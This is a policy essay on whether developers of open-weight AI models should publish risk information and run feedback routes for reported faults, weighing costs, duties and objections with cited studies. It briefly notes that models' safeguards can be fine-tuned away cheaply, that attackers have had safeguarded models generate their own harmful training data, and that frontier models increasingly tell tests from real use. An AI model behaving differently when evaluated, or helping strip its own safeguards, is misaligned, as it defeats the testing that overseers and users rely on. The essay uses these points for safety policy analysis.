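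Across these companies, it is easier to find an address for reports than a commitment about how the company will handle them. Publishing an address takes almost no work, but answering reports takes staff time for as long as people use the model. People could still be using downloaded weights years after the developer has moved on to other products.

### What happens after release

DeepSeek says it will continue to monitor public reports and research about its released models. This is a sensible minimum, since journalists and researchers may discover a problem without contacting the company. This monitoring will miss faults that people notice but never publish, and a working feedback route would help most with those.

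Developers cannot observe downloaded models directly, but Tse and colleagues suggest several indirect methods. A company can study abuse of similar models on its own servers and assume that people who run the weights privately are trying the same things. It can examine altered versions uploaded to public platforms and share warnings with other developers. It can also embed a hidden signal, called a watermark or fingerprint, that helps to identify text from the model or trace an altered version to the original. People can remove these signals with some effort, and none of the methods reveals what happens on a computer that never connects to a public service.

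Developers themselves admit that open models are hard to monitor. Tse and colleagues cite the second version of Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework as evidence that monitoring of open-weight models remains underdeveloped. If a company with Meta's resources cannot track its models after release, a smaller company is even less likely to manage it, and both must depend on other people to report problems.

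It is less settled how a developer should respond to bad news about a released model. If the model moves into the red zone of the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, responsibility shifts to what Tse and colleagues call ecosystem-level responses. Hosts might check who is downloading the model or watch how customers use it, and companies that run the model might add filters. Somebody has to notify these hosts and companies, which is harder with re-uploaded derivatives because they do not reliably keep the original model's terms.

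Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, shows the limits of responding late. Transformer reports that people discovered only after the model's release that it could generate child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies continued to circulate.

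## The argument for expecting disclosure and a feedback route

Most developers of open models break no rule when they publish weights without risk information or a feedback route. The argument that they should nevertheless provide both has five premises:

1. People who build on a model make choices that depend on its hazards.
2. The developer knows these hazards, or can find them more cheaply than every builder could separately.
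3. Nobody can recall released weights, so whatever accompanies them is the developer's best chance to inform everyone who takes them.
4. People defend openness partly because outsiders can find faults, and this helps only if the findings reach someone who can act.
5. Someone who exposes others to a risk and can cheaply warn them ought to do so.

Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 support an expectation of risk information, and premises 4 and 5 support a feedback route.

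### Whether builders use risk information

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on existing models and surveyed another 86. Those surveyed gave high importance ratings to eight kinds of failure, from biased output to leaked data, with averages between 4.21 and 4.56 out of 5.

Only five of the 16 interviewees described looking up a model's ethical or robustness problems before using it, while eight relied on the company that supplied it. One said of Meta's models, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Fourteen tested for failures, though some tried only a few random prompts. The interviewers asked open questions, so other interviewees may read model cards but not have mentioned it.

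Builders may also skip the documentation because it tells them little. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023), 11 of 12 engineers had encountered inadequate or inconsistent documentation on Hugging Face, and most used a model's popularity as a sign that others trusted it. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, poor documentation and staff shortages tied for the highest average agreement score among obstacles to handling failures. These findings suggest that builders want better documentation than they get, although people who ask for it do not always read it.

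*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether detailed model cards increase downloads. In November 2022, the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had short cards or none, in batches of 16 and 26. They compared weekly downloads over the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 29% in the smaller batch (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. Downloads rose by about 2% in both the larger batch and its comparison group. Thanksgiving fell in the three weeks after the larger batch received its cards and may have hidden an effect.

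The experiment suggests that cards can influence which models people choose, but it is not evidence that people weigh the hazards. A good card also explains what a model does and how to run it, which could account for all the extra downloads. A frank warning might even reduce downloads by steering away people the model doesn't suit.

The same problem affects studies that link documentation to popularity. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that the 1,000 most popular models in its sample had much better documentation than the 1,000 least popular. The study scored each card by checking for five sections, only one of which covered limitations. Popular models may also have better cards because large companies can afford to write them. *Learning From the Best* (2026) acknowledges a similar weakness in its own measures, which record a card's length,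 links and code but cannot distinguish a long general card from one that explains responsible use.

Evidence about explicit warnings is less encouraging. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged, for example because loading the file could run hidden code. It found 3,757 of them (22.1%) named in projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The code analysed for recurring patterns showed no sign that developers checked where a model came from or made it safe before loading it. Some had switched on a setting that lets a downloaded model run its own code. Some projects may have adopted a model before it was flagged, and the most frequently named model exists only for software testing, but the findings still show that a public warning does not remove a model from use.

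The way risk information is presented makes some difference to how usable developers find it. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), 235 people, including 65 AI developers, compared a short card about an AI system's risks and benefits with a full report. The developers gave the card a usability score of 67 and the report 59, though some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. A short card that links to the full results would serve both readers who want a summary and those who need more detail.

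The first premise therefore holds for some builders. Many others choose models by reputation, so published risk information helps them only if hosts, researchers or journalists read it and a careless developer's reputation suffers as a result.

### What the developer knows

Developers' clearest advantage over outsiders is that they know how their models were made. Researchers can sometimes tell from the weights alone which model descends from which, but Casper and colleagues report that tracing these links across a platform like Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons, and that the methods work poorly on models merged from several parents. A developer can name the parent model in one line. It also knows what it filtered out of the training data, which outsiders can only infer from the model's behaviour.

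The advantage is smaller for hazards that depend on how people use the model. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, argue that nobody can assure the safety of an AI system without considering its intended use. Gao and colleagues interviewed someone who was building speech recognition for children in several rural areas. The team worked with local organisations to collect recordings of different accents, because the model might otherwise have systematically misrecognised some speakers' words. The original developer could have warned that it had tested few accents, but was unlikely to know how the model would perform for those children.

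Sometimes the developer does not know the hazards either. Engineers told Jiang and colleagues that the people who publish models do not always measure robustness. The premise then holds only if the developer can find out cheaply, and costs vary. Casper and colleagues point out that training away a model's safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so any competent outsider can show that the safeguards can be removed. Measuring what the altered model can then do in biology or hacking takes specialist tests and far more money, as OpenAI's study of gpt-oss showed.

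Some months after a popular model's release, the community may know more about it than the developer does, since thousands of people have used it in ways the developer never tried. Casper and colleagues note, for example, that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. But by the time outsiders have studied a model thoroughly, many of its users may have moved on to another that nobody outside the developer has examined. Jones and colleagues compared four snapshots of the 1,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face between 2022 and 2024 and found that about half the list changed from one snapshot to the next.

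The developer usually knows the most about a model at release, when builders are choosing which one to use. Afterwards, the developer still knows the most about the model's origins and training, but others often learn more about how it behaves in particular uses.

### One evaluation or several hundred

Engineers told Jiang and colleagues about a laborious routine of downloading a few models, fine-tuning them, testing them and comparing the results. If hundreds of companies do this separately, they pay for much of the same work many times. The following example uses invented numbers to show when one published test of how often a model gives dangerous medical advice would cost less than separate ones.

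| Quantity (all values invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Developer's cost to run the evaluation and publish it (C) | $30,000 |
| Companies that deploy the model (N) | 400 |
| One company's cost to repeat the evaluation (c) | $6,000 |
| Share of companies that would test for themselves if the developer published nothing (s) | 10% |
| Expected loss that a company could avoid by knowing the result: a 2% chance of losing $20,000 (e) | $400 |
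| Share of companies that would read the published result and act on it (r) | 30% |
| Share of its own testing cost that such a company would save (v) | 50% |

Four hundred separate tests would cost $2.4 million. If every company would otherwise repeat the test, and could rely entirely on the published result, publication would pay for itself once five companies used the model.

The table assumes much less. Of the 400 companies, 120 read the result and act on it. Twelve of these would have tested the model themselves, and each saves half the cost, or $36,000 in total. The other 108 would have gone without a test, and each avoids an expected loss of $400, or $43,200 in total. The combined benefit is $79,200, still more than twice the developer's cost. The break-even number of companies is:

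N = C ÷ (r × [s × v × c + (1 − s) × e]) = 30,000 ÷ 198, or about 152.

Whether publication breaks even depends heavily on what share of companies read the published result and act on it. With 400 companies, it breaks even if just over 11% do. If none do, it can't break even, however many companies there are.

Whether the developer has already run the test matters even more. Liang, Rajani and colleagues spent an average of 40 minutes writing each of their detailed model cards. If writing up an existing result costs $500, again an invented figure, three companies are enough to justify it. The case for publishing known hazards is therefore strong even for obscure models, but whether new tests are justified depends on how many people will use the model and how badly it could hurt them.

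The example leaves out losses to patients and other third parties, and including them would lower the break-even point. It also assumes that readers can trust the published result. Two of the engineers interviewed by Jiang and colleagues had sometimes followed a developer's published steps, with the same data and even the same hardware, and still failed to reproduce the claimed performance. A company that expects this will run its own test anyway, so the published result won't save it any money.

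In the example, the developer pays the whole $30,000, while other companies receive the $79,200. A developer that considers only its own budget may not run the test, even though the total benefit exceeds the cost. Casper and colleagues similarly describe safety research on open-weight models as a collective good that private companies have limited incentives to provide. They call for openness about research, methods and evaluations, "not just weights". An expectation shared across the field could supply some of the missing incentive, because a developer that published nothing would lose standing with its peers.

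### Why the moment of release matters

Model weights cannot be recalled once released, and Kapoor and colleagues note that weights alone provide only limited transparency. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues more generally that deciding which components to release, and to whom, does not give people all the information they need to weigh long-term risks and benefits.

The developer controls both the model and the page where people first get it only at release. After that, copies get separated from their documentation. Nguyen and colleagues followed one flagged text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 public applications, and five repositories distributed it inside ready-to-run software packages. Someone who installs such a package may never see the model's page. Other people had fine-tuned the classifier into 24 new models, and only four of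 those had moved to a safer file format.

This supports publishing early, but it also shows that the premise is too strong. Even a perfect card on the first day would not inform everyone who takes the weights, because many people get them from someone else. Developers can also inform users after release. The cards that Liang, Rajani and colleagues added to existing models were available to everyone who visited those pages afterwards, and a developer can revise a card whenever it learns something. Publishing a warning with the weights reaches the most early users, some of whom will pass the model on. The most serious warnings are more likely to reach later users if the developer includes them in the files distributed with the weights as well as on the download page.

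### What happens to faults that outsiders find

The claim that openness makes AI safer has prominent supporters. In October 2023, Mozilla and Columbia University coordinated an open letter, eventually signed by more than 1,800 people, that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety and security. In November 2024, the two institutions brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. In its proceedings, François and colleagues conclude that openness can improve safety through independent scrutiny, mitigation by many separate groups, and oversight from more than one culture. They define openness as transparent weights together with compatible tools and public governance, so they don't claim that open weights alone are enough.

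François and colleagues support this with examples of research that depends on access. Google's Gemma Scope tools let researchers examine the internal activity of its Gemma 2 models. Outsiders who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its answers can calculate accuracy measures that some closed services do not allow. They also cite the US cybersecurity agency CISA on the long debate over publishing security tools that attackers could use. According to CISA, most security specialists think the benefits to defenders outweigh the harm.

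These examples show that openness helps outsiders learn about models, but not how often finding a fault in a released model leads to a correction. Other evidence on this is thin. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) studies failures that users reported in the official GitHub repositories of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, which it selected partly because users and core developers communicate there directly. It excluded Mistral's main repository, which had fewer than 30 closed reports. So some developers handle many reports, but they may close a report because they fixed the fault, answered the user or decided to do nothing.

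The weights are the hardest part to correct. An engineer told Jiang and colleagues that one developer had not retrained a large language model with known pretraining problems because the model was too large. At the DEF CON exercise with OLMo, a valid report led to a change in the model card but not in the weights. Supporters of openness can fairly reply that corrections to documentation, filters and later versions also make people safer. But having "many eyes" on a model still helps less than it does with ordinary software, where the maintainer can usually repair the released program.

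Outsiders can also be wrong. In 2023, researchers at MIT reported that open language models could help a malicious user learn how to create pandemic pathogens, and recommended against letting model weights proliferate. Kapoor and colleagues object that the researchers did not compare the models with ordinary internet searches. RAND and OpenAI later made that comparison, and neither found that people using a language model did significantly better than people using only the internet. Someone has to check outside findings before others act on them, which is one purpose of triage in a feedback route.

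Many reports probably never reach the model's developer. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, collecting users' feedback about AI failures was the practice builders were least likely to follow, and 12.8% never did it. Several open-source developers told the interviewers that they released software "as is" and rarely looked at feedback. A person who gets a harmful answer from an application will usually complain to the application's maker, if to anyone. The model's developer will hear of it only if the maker pays attention to the complaint and has somewhere to send it. People harmed by an application they never used, such as a patient whose doctor relied on a faulty transcript, have an even less direct route to the developer.

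Fear of legal action can also stop people from reporting. Casper and colleagues note that some major developers of open-weight models do not consistently promise legal protection to people who test in good faith, and even put legal or technical obstacles in their way. A feedback route works better if the developer says it welcomes the testing that leads to reports.

Findings can help even if they never reach the developer, because anyone with the weights can add a filter or train a corrected version. François and colleagues regard this freedom as one of the main safety benefits of openness. But a company that quietly repairs its own copy protects only its own customers. The premise that findings help only if they reach "someone who can act" is sound if that phrase includes hosts and other builders, in which case it supports a route that passes reports on to them as well as to the developer.

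### Whether a gift carries a duty to warn

The first four premises are factual, and without a moral premise they show only that disclosure would be useful. Kapoor and colleagues come close to such a premise when they recommend that developers of open models state which responsible AI practices they have carried out and which they leave to people who build products. They present this as a way to divide responsibility clearly. Someone could accept that recommendation and still doubt that a person who gives something away owes the recipients anything.

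Suppose a man gives his neighbour an old ladder. He does not owe her a good one, but if he knows that a rung is cracked, he ought to tell her. Telling her takes one sentence, and she could break a leg if he doesn't. A fall would be just as serious even though she paid nothing. An "as is" label would not help much, because she would learn from it only that he promises nothing. By accepting the ladder, she may accept the risk of defects that neither of them knows about, but not of one that he knows about and hides.

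The case for disclosure is even stronger for a model, because the neighbour could inspect the rungs herself, whereas nobody can find a model's flaws by reading its weights. A company that releases weights to attract customers to its paid services is also not simply making a gift.

However, the premise covers only warnings that take little effort. Nobody thinks the neighbour must hire an engineer before giving away a ladder, and a volunteer who has tested nothing can satisfy the premise by saying so. A duty to run expensive evaluations requires a further claim, for example that people who expose very many others to a risk, or anyone to a catastrophic one, must take reasonable steps to find out about it. Most people accept something like that for a company that hands out ten thousand ladders. This claim fits a large developer much better than a student who uploads a fine-tuned model.

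A warning, like a flaw report, also does little good when the recipient is the source of the danger. Gao and colleagues sorted 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database by kind of failure, with more than one label allowed per incident. Half involved unreliable systems, 31% irresponsible or unintended use, and 28% malicious use. The database covers all kinds of AI and depends on what people choose to submit, so the shares may differ for open models. Still, the figures suggest that many failures involve people who meant no harm and might have heeded a warning. For malicious uses, a duty to warn can at most require informing hosts and those who defend potential victims. Whether to release the model is a separate moral question.

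The premise gives less support to a feedback route. If the man learns a week later that the rung is cracked, he ought to call his neighbour, but it is less obvious that he must answer calls about the ladder for years. Publishing an address takes almost no effort, but reading, checking and answering reports takes continuing work, so the word "cheaply" may no longer apply. A developer with many users and paid staff can probably still manage it. The premise may require a volunteer only to state clearly that nobody is maintaining the model.

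### When only one of the two makes sense

A feedback route has its own costs and benefits. Suppose the developer in the earlier example receives 200 reports a year and spends $300 on each, for a total of $60,000. Each valid report of a new hazard leads to a warning, and 30% of the 400 companies act on it and avoid an expected loss of $400 each. One valid report is then worth $48,000, and the route breaks even with two a year. If the warning reaches only 5% of the companies, a valid report is worth $8,000 and the developer needs eight. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate that the value of a feedback route depends on how many reports reveal something new and how many people hear about it afterwards, while the value of the published evaluation depended on what the developer could find out before release.

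A research group that is about to disband has a clear reason to publish risk information without a feedback route. It can publish everything it knows alongside the weights, and builders can use that information for years, but nobody will be left to answer reports. It could ask a host or another group to handle the reports. If none agrees, the group does nothing wrong by closing its inbox, provided it says so.

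A small company that tests its model honestly and finds few risks will publish a short model card. If hospitals and schools then adopt the model for purposes the company never considered, they will discover hazards that no release document could have listed, and the company will need a way to hear about them.

A feedback route can also help people who never read model cards. When a report leads a hosting company to repair a filter, or the developer to improve the next version, everyone who uses the corrected service benefits. This is a reason to want developers to accept reports even if builders ignore documentation.

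## The argument against, and the replies

Someone can agree that risk information and feedback routes are useful and still think it wrong to expect developers to provide them. Some objectors argue that developers owe nothing beyond the weights. Others argue that the work would cost too much or do harm.

### Work given away "as is"

A programmer who publishes model weights under the MIT or Apache licence has made no promises to users. Nobody has to download the weights, and those who do have accepted terms that disclaim all warranties. If giving work away created obligations, people would have a reason to give away less, and much open-source software comes from people who were free to stop whenever they liked. On this view, asking a programmer to list hazards or monitor an inbox means asking for unpaid labour from someone who has already given more than they had to.

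This argument depends on two assumptions, that attaching duties to gifts reduces giving and that the recipient's consent settles what the giver owes. The first is plausible when the duties are heavy. A programmer who had to answer questions for five years might well keep the model private, but few programmers would do so to avoid writing one sentence about a fault they already know of.

The assumption about consent fails for people who never accepted the licence, such as patients at a clinic that builds a note-taking tool on a model known by the model's developer to invent drug doses. The developer may reply that several other people handled the model before it was used on the patients. Casper and colleagues describe how open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, across several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable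 for harm. This is a fair defence against a charge of causing a particular injury, but it does not excuse silence about a known hazard, since the people at later stages had less chance of discovering it.

The objection is right that developers have no duty to repair a model, support its users or answer messages indefinitely. "As is" is an acceptable reply to a request for a fix. A developer can also add "I have not tested this model for safety and will not maintain it", which gives downloaders more information than the standard disclaimer.

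### The burden on volunteers

Chakraborti and colleagues point out that some uses, such as medical diagnosis and defence, need specialist evaluation, and that volunteers and short-term contributors may be unable to afford comprehensive tests. Developers' motives range from altruism to popularity and professional development, so many have no budget or customers. Norms are enforced through blame, and the blame here would fall most heavily on the people least able to comply. In Hugging Face's own study, the risks section was the hardest part of a model card to complete, which suggests that even writing about risks is a burden.

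The burden on developers depends on whether they must look for hazards or only report what they know. Liang, Rajani and colleagues took an average of 40 minutes to write a detailed model card. At that rate, writing cards for all 456,545 usable projects in the survey by Chakraborti and colleagues would take about 304,000 hours, or 170 working years of 1,800 hours each. If every developer also spent two days on safety tests, an invented figure, the tests would take 7.3 million hours, or about 4,060 working years. Much of that effort would go into models that hardly anyone runs, because usage on Hugging Face is heavily concentrated in a minority of projects.

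Forty minutes is not much to ask of one person, and a narrower question would take less time. A risks section may be hard to write partly because it leads people to imagine every harm a model could do. A volunteer can more easily say what went wrong when they used the model and what they did not test.

The objection therefore shows that volunteers shouldn't generally be expected to run safety tests, but it is a weak argument against asking them to write a few honest sentences. It also doesn't show that small teams produce only harmless models. Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight variants fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, and one person can upload such a variant.

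### Fewer open releases

Evaluation costs depend little on the size of the developer. The $30,000 evaluation in the earlier example would add 0.3% to a $10 million training budget, the reported figure for a competitive model from Databricks. For a student who spent $100 on fine-tuning, the same evaluation would cost 300 times as much as the fine-tuning. Expecting the same of every developer would therefore favour large companies, and some small developers would stop publishing weights.

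The public would lose something if developers stopped releasing open weights. Tse and colleagues list benefits that closed services cannot easily match. Some research on how models work internally requires access to the parameters. Organisations can keep sensitive data on their premises, and users without reliable internet access can run a model offline. Small teams can adapt models to languages and professions that large developers neglect, and competition keeps AI capability from concentrating in a few firms.

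*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives indirect estimates of the economic stakes. A European Commission study put the value of open science to the EU's economy at €65–95 billion a year. GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, 98% more than the year before. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that evidence specific to advanced open-weight models is limited. Neither figure shows how many releases an expectation of disclosure would prevent.

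The objection also has an international version. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. If only American developers faced a burdensome expectation, users could switch to foreign models whose documentation might be no better. But DeepSeek has promised to publish evaluation summaries and Z.AI helped write a risk framework, which makes it less likely that Chinese developers would ignore a shared norm.

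The best reply comes from Hugging Face, a company that depends on open releases. In 2024 the US government asked for comments on the risks and benefits of open weights. Hugging Face's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration Request for Comments* defends open release at length, but also recommends that developers keep information about their systems up to date and publicly disclose biases and vulnerabilities as they identify them. It argues that openness helps people find flaws, but is less effective when documentation is poor.

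A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers keeps patients' records private from the developer, but it also loses the developer's monitoring and filters, so it has a greater need to know the model's faults than a customer of a closed service does.

Hugging Face also says that socially responsible teams take longer to reproduce closed models openly, because they address legal and ethical concerns first. Such delays are a real drawback and a good reason not to demand expensive tests or outside approval for every model. The case against publishing what a developer already knows is much weaker. The Apertus team released its models' weights, code and training sources along with an account of the models' limitations, so thorough disclosure need not prevent an open release.

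### An inbox nobody can staff

Suppose a small team publishes an address for reports about its model, receives 200 a year and has time for 100. After two years it has a backlog of 200, and anyone who writes then will wait two years for an answer. Someone who follows the custom of coordinated disclosure may stay silent for the first 90 days, believing that the team is working on the problem. Without the address, they might have written to the host or warned other users publicly, so an unread inbox can delay a warning.

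The organisers of the OLMo exercise had to tighten their rules on the first day, even with a panel on site to judge reports, and a volunteer cannot match that effort. An ignored message may also create legal trouble, because it proves that someone told the developer about the fault.

These are objections to publishing an address without staff to handle the reports. Such an address is not a feedback route. A team with little time can limit what it accepts and set an automatic reply that says when someone will read the message. The reply could also tell the reporter to publish the report or contact the host if they hear nothing by a given date. A team with no time can say that nobody reads reports.

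Some developers share weights through torrents, which let users pass copies directly to each other. Hugging Face notes that this method provides no way to update the information that came with the files. A developer who uses torrents has to say in the original release where any later warnings will appear.

### Boilerplate and false assurance

People who must fill in a form often put in as little effort as possible. Model cards already contain many general disclaimers, as Chae and colleagues complained, and a requirement could add more. Worse, readers may trust a model more because it has a card. In the earlier example, 40 of 400 companies would test a model themselves if its developer published nothing. If an empty card persuaded half of those companies that the developer had done the testing, there would be 20 fewer tests and no new information.

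Detailed results can mislead readers too. Tse and colleagues warn that some tests of tamper resistance make safeguards look more durable than they are. Frontier models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer could in good faith report a reassuring result that is wrong.

A published policy can give false assurance in the same way. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released what were then its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

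One remedy is to judge disclosures by the quality of the evidence. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, propose four criteria for deciding whether an evaluation says enough about a risk to be worth requiring:

- **Realistic.** The test reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information.
- **Sensitive.** It can detect meaningful differences in performance, so it is neither so easy that every model passes nor so hard that every model fails.
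- **Specific.** It measures something that matters to the risk in question.
- **Rigorous.** Its measurements are valid and reliable.

Mougan and colleagues wrote these criteria for regulators, but a reader can also apply them to a model card. A refusal rate of 99% means little if every recent model scores 99% on the same questions. A high score for general programming doesn't show whether a model can break into a network.

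Shorter forms would also help. A student who would copy someone else's answers into 40 compulsory fields may write their own answers to four questions. "Not tested" should be an acceptable answer, because a cautious company can then see the gap and run its own test.

The objection still partly holds, so the number of model cards should not be used as a measure of success. A template cannot make a developer honest, and readers have to take the developer's word for the results until someone repeats a sample of the tests. But when the weights are open, anyone who has the test materials can do this.

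### Candour and legal exposure

Suppose a developer writes in its model card that the model recommended a dangerous dose in response to 4% of medical test questions. A lawyer for an injured patient can then show that the developer knew about the problem, while a competitor that never ran the test can say it didn't know. If courts and customers penalize the disclosure and excuse the ignorance, the developer that looked hardest for faults will suffer most, and fear of legal exposure will soon lead its lawyers to replace the 4% figure with boilerplate such as "may produce inaccurate content".

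Legal uncertainty adds to the worry. Tse and colleagues note that it is not yet settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. A large company can pay for legal advice, but a volunteer may decide it is safest to write nothing.

Withholding risk information may also expose a developer to legal risk. Many legal systems hold manufacturers liable if they fail to warn of dangers they knew about or should have discovered. A clear warning can help a manufacturer's defence, and a hidden test result may come out during a lawsuit anyway. It is less certain how far such rules apply to model weights released for free.

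The greater danger is that developers will stop testing. A developer that hides a bad result risks exposure, and one that publishes it gives critics something to quote, but one that never ran the test avoids both problems. If peers blame developers only for concealing what they know, developers have more reason not to test. For capable models, the norm also has to cover failure to test.

Legislators could change these incentives with a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from certain legal claims if they meet set conditions. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) calls for a safe harbour covering open weights. Such a rule would encourage candour if it protected only developers who publish their test results and correct them when they learn more. Unconditional immunity would not encourage disclosure, and no safe harbour should cover statements the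 developer knows to be false.

A norm of publishing risk information would reduce one disadvantage of doing so. Chakraborti and colleagues note that developers may worry about losing users if they have to disclose risks. A developer that lists its model's faults can look worse than rivals that list none. If all comparable developers were expected to publish such lists and did, customers would have to compare the faults, and a developer without a list would look suspicious.

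The objection strongly supports protecting honest developers, but it does little to justify letting them say nothing. Until the law is clearer, some developers will still be worse off for being candid.

### Telling misusers which model to choose

If a report showed that one model writes working attacks on hospital software and another does not, it would help hospital security staff. It would also help a criminal, who could download the more dangerous model the same day. This objection to publishing is strongest if misusers do not already know which models are dangerous and would gain more from the report than defenders would.

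Misusers can often make a reasonable guess about which model would be most useful to them without any report. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured the biochemical and cyber capabilities of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. They removed the safeguards with several techniques and found that, as model size increased, dangerous capabilities grew substantially and the gap between the safeguarded and altered models widened. Someone choosing a model for harm could therefore start with the largest one they can run, and developers usually advertise the size. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. Anyone able to do that can probably also run their own tests.

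The details of a test can help an attacker more than its result does. Hugging Face points out that anyone fine-tuning a model for harm must still collect examples of harmful uses, so limiting access to such datasets adds some protection. It adds little against attackers who only want to remove refusals, since Tse and colleagues cite research in which attackers got the safeguarded model to write the necessary examples itself. Withholding specialist material, such as data that OpenAI used to train altered models in biology, probably makes more difference.

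A developer with a worrying result can publish all of it, publish a summary, or share the details in confidence.

| Option | What people receive | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone gets the scores, prompts, harmful outputs and method of removing safeguards | Anyone can repeat the test | Attackers get usable instructions |
| Summary with details withheld | Everyone gets the risk area, test conditions, scores and conclusion, with a note of what is missing | Users, hosts and defenders know what to prepare for | Outsiders cannot fully check the result, and misusers still learn which model scored highest |
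| Confidential sharing | Chosen evaluators, hosts or public agencies get everything | Specialists can check the result and act on it | Downloaders learn nothing, and the developer may choose who knows |

Suppose a developer finds that its model, once altered, can discover unknown flaws in software that hospitals use. Publishing the flaws would put patients at risk. The developer should report each flaw to the people who maintain the software and give the method to an independent evaluator. It could then publish how many test tasks the model solved, under what conditions, and how other models performed. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss.

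Developers can usually publish the details of ordinary faults in full. An attacker gains little from knowing that a model invents legal citations or misunderstands certain accents, and the details let other people reproduce the problem.

Sometimes even a summary is dangerous, because a model has a rare capability that nobody would guess from its size. If the developer discovers the capability before release, its reason for hiding the finding is also a reason to withhold the weights. If the developer discovers it after release, it can tell hosts and defenders first and publish a summary after a fixed delay. Hosts could use the time to restrict downloads, add a warning or direct users to a safer model. The delay should be short, because anyone with the weights could also discover the capability.

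The objection therefore justifies withholding instructions and occasionally delaying a result, but it gives developers no reason to hide that they ran a test or to withhold a summary indefinitely.

### Proportionality

Much of the remaining objection is to treating every developer alike. The main reply is that expectations should rise with a model's capability, its reach and the developer's resources. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. One of their developers wanted a small model that was cheap to run, while another was working towards artificial general intelligence. A rule demanding enough for the second developer would be too demanding for the first.

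Proportionality is also a principle of EU law. It requires public measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues apply it to evaluations of AI models, drawing on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office. To put their account in symbols, let I(e) be the information that an evaluation e provides about a risk, and B(e) its burden, including money, time and interference with the developer's business.

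- The evaluation is **suitable** if I(e) ≥ I_min, the least information that would make it worth running.
- It is **necessary** if no alternative e′ has I(e′) ≥ I(e) and B(e′) < B(e).
- It is **balanced** if B(e) does not clearly outweigh I(e), given the model's risk and the developer's capacity.

The symbols simplify the problem, because one test may reveal more than another about one aspect of a risk but less about a different aspect. Mougan and colleagues say that comparing tests requires several measures and, where the evidence is incomplete, a value judgement.

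The example given for the method is an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source code. HonestCyberEval is a test that takes few resources to run and points the model towards the faulty lines. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but passing the test is only weak evidence that a model could carry one out. BountyBench comes closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers a wider range of tasks, but evaluators must set up several systems to run it. CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws in highly realistic conditions, and appears to take the most resources.

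An evaluator can begin with the cheap test and stop if the model clearly fails it. If the result is inconclusive or suggests a higher risk, the evaluator moves to more demanding tests until reasonably confident. This answers much of the complaint about small developers, because many weak models would need only the first test.

Open weights complicate that first step, because a model may fail a screening test only because it refuses to answer. The evaluator may then have to test a version that does not refuse. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that most existing evaluation practices suit closed models and miss risk factors specific to open weights. They propose proportional approaches and compare them with what developers did between 2025 and April 2026. Of 37 open-weight model families, only one fulfilled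 approaches 1 to 4, and most fulfilled none.

That finding could mean that developers neglect appropriate tests, or that the standard requires more than most can yet supply. One family met the standard, so it is achievable. In either case, few developers currently bear the burden that the objectors fear.

An evaluation proportionate to the risks of open weights should, for a strong model, include a simulated attack in which a well-equipped team alters the weights. For a weak model, a screening test that accounts for refusals may be enough. Tse and colleagues expect documentation even for the lowest-risk releases, so every release would include some risk information.

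Limited resources should not excuse everything. Mougan and colleagues would weigh a burden against the developer's size and capacity, but also ask how far the developer created its own constraints. A company that leaves three days for testing before an announced launch cannot fairly complain about lack of time. Two people who strip the safeguards from a frontier model have few resources, but the result may be as dangerous as a large company's release. If they can't run the tests such a model needs, they can find someone else to run them or not publish it.

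### Three test cases

The following table applies these expectations to three imaginary releases.

| | Student's fine-tune | University model | Frontier release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A small existing model trained further on Welsh legal texts | A mid-sized model trained from scratch for medical notes | A model at or near the level of the best closed ones |
| Risk information | Parent model, data, purpose, known faults and what the student did not test | The same, plus filtering of the data and error rates by language and type of patient | Full safety results, worst-case and marginal risk, and reasons for release |
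| Testing | None required; a comparison of refusals with the parent is useful | Tests for the intended use and cheap screening for severe risks, with more if the results are unclear | Tests on altered versions, with an outside audit |
| Feedback route | A working address, or a statement that nobody reads reports | A shared mailbox with a response time and closing date | Permanent staff, a private channel for sensitive findings and public notices |

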